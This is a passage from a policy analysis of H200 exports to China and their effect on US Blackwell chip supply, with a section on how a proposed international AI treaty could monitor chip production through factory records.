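CSIS is right that Nvidia cannot put H200 memory into a Rubin, but its comparison leaves out Blackwell, which uses the same family of logic processes as the H200 and, in the B200, the same type of HBM stack. The rule refers to chips of a "similar node", so Blackwell counts. Differences in packaging are a better argument for CSIS. CoWoS-S lines had spare capacity in mid-2025, so Nvidia could have packaged H200s on them without packaging fewer Blackwells. IFP accepts that shifting shared factory equipment takes longer than redirecting a shared part.

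The size of the loss depends on which input is scarce. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, because an H200 has six HBM stacks and a B200 has eight. The table repeats the calculation for the other inputs. It uses Morgan Stanley's figures for chips per CoWoS wafer, treats the B200 like the B300 and ignores differences in yield.

| Input | Amount in 100,000 H200s | B200s it could supply |
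|---|---|---|
| HBM | 600,000 stacks | 75,000 |
| CoWoS | 3,700 wafers | 52,000 |
| Logic | 100,000 dies | 50,000 |

Making all 75,000 B200s would take 50,000 more logic dies and about 1,700 more CoWoS wafers than the H200s use. But IFP argues that logic and packaging capacity is also fully booked. If Nvidia could not get more of either, the H200s' inputs would be enough for only about 50,000 B200s.

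The number of B200s lost affects IFP's claim that the United States loses more computing power than China gains. With 75,000 B200s, the loss is 1.7 times the computing power of the exported H200s, and with 50,000 it is about 1.1 times. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If US customers would otherwise have received that share of the 50,000 B200s, they would lose the equivalent of 85,000 H200s, less than the 100,000 that China gains. The exports could therefore still break the rule without the United States losing more than China gains.

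Exporting H200s from stock uses no foundry capacity because the chips are already built, but it could still delay a US order if a US customer wanted the same chips. IFP finds only weak public evidence of this. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests little remaining demand. But the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s for $27,000, below the $30,000 to $34,000 that US online sellers charged, so some US buyers might have bought them at the Chinese price. IFP recommends that officials check this by asking applicants for their orders and prices.

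How closely officials check export applications may matter as much as how the rules are worded. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Beijing's decisions then limited the trade. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. Another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Their components had been used, but the finished chips were not adding computing power in the US or China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip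 sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the US government issued new export rules on 16 November, so the January rule may no longer apply in full.

### Monitoring production under an international agreement

Some proposed agreements on AI would give inspectors the factory records that analysts lack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to stop countries from building AI much smarter than humans until they can do so safely. Inspectors would monitor the production of logic and HBM, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly until they are installed in a declared data centre. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

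Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies make the inputs, and perhaps only two or three plants made the logic for most AI chips when they wrote. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how companies could document each transfer of components, and how inspectors could audit inventories and check that factories have the capacity they claim.

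Such records would replace the least certain parts of the estimates. Analysts could use TSMC's wafer counts by customer instead of dividing revenue by an assumed price, and its test results instead of assumed yields. Packaging records would show when each chip used its components, so analysts would no longer have to assume a fixed lag. The improvement could be greatest for China, where public figures for SMIC's capacity and yield imply between 1.5 million and 5 million Huawei 910Cs a year if every advanced wafer went to that chip.

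The treaty would need much more precise data than public estimates provide. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and seven B300s would exceed that threshold. At $15 per gigabyte, the $3.6 billion of HBM that Epoch AI left unassigned for 2025 would be enough for about 830,000 B300s, before packaging losses.

Inspectors with full records could instead check that the number of HBM stacks a supplier made equals the total in finished chips, stock and scrap. They would have to count the scrap themselves, because a plant that reported a packaging yield of 89% when the true yield was 90% could hide about 11,000 B300s for every million it made. The draft treaty would treat defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and the same rule could apply to factory rejects.

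Monitoring HBM alone would also miss chips such as Huawei's 950PR, which does not use HBM and makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate of Ascend production in 2026. Inspectors would have to find those chips through their logic dies at SMIC.

Factory records such as TSMC's order book would also help with the H200 condition, by showing which customers were waiting for the same production lines and how many wafers they had requested. Officials would still have to judge which of those customers would have received the capacity, because TSMC decides how to divide its wafers and Nvidia decides which chips to make with its share.
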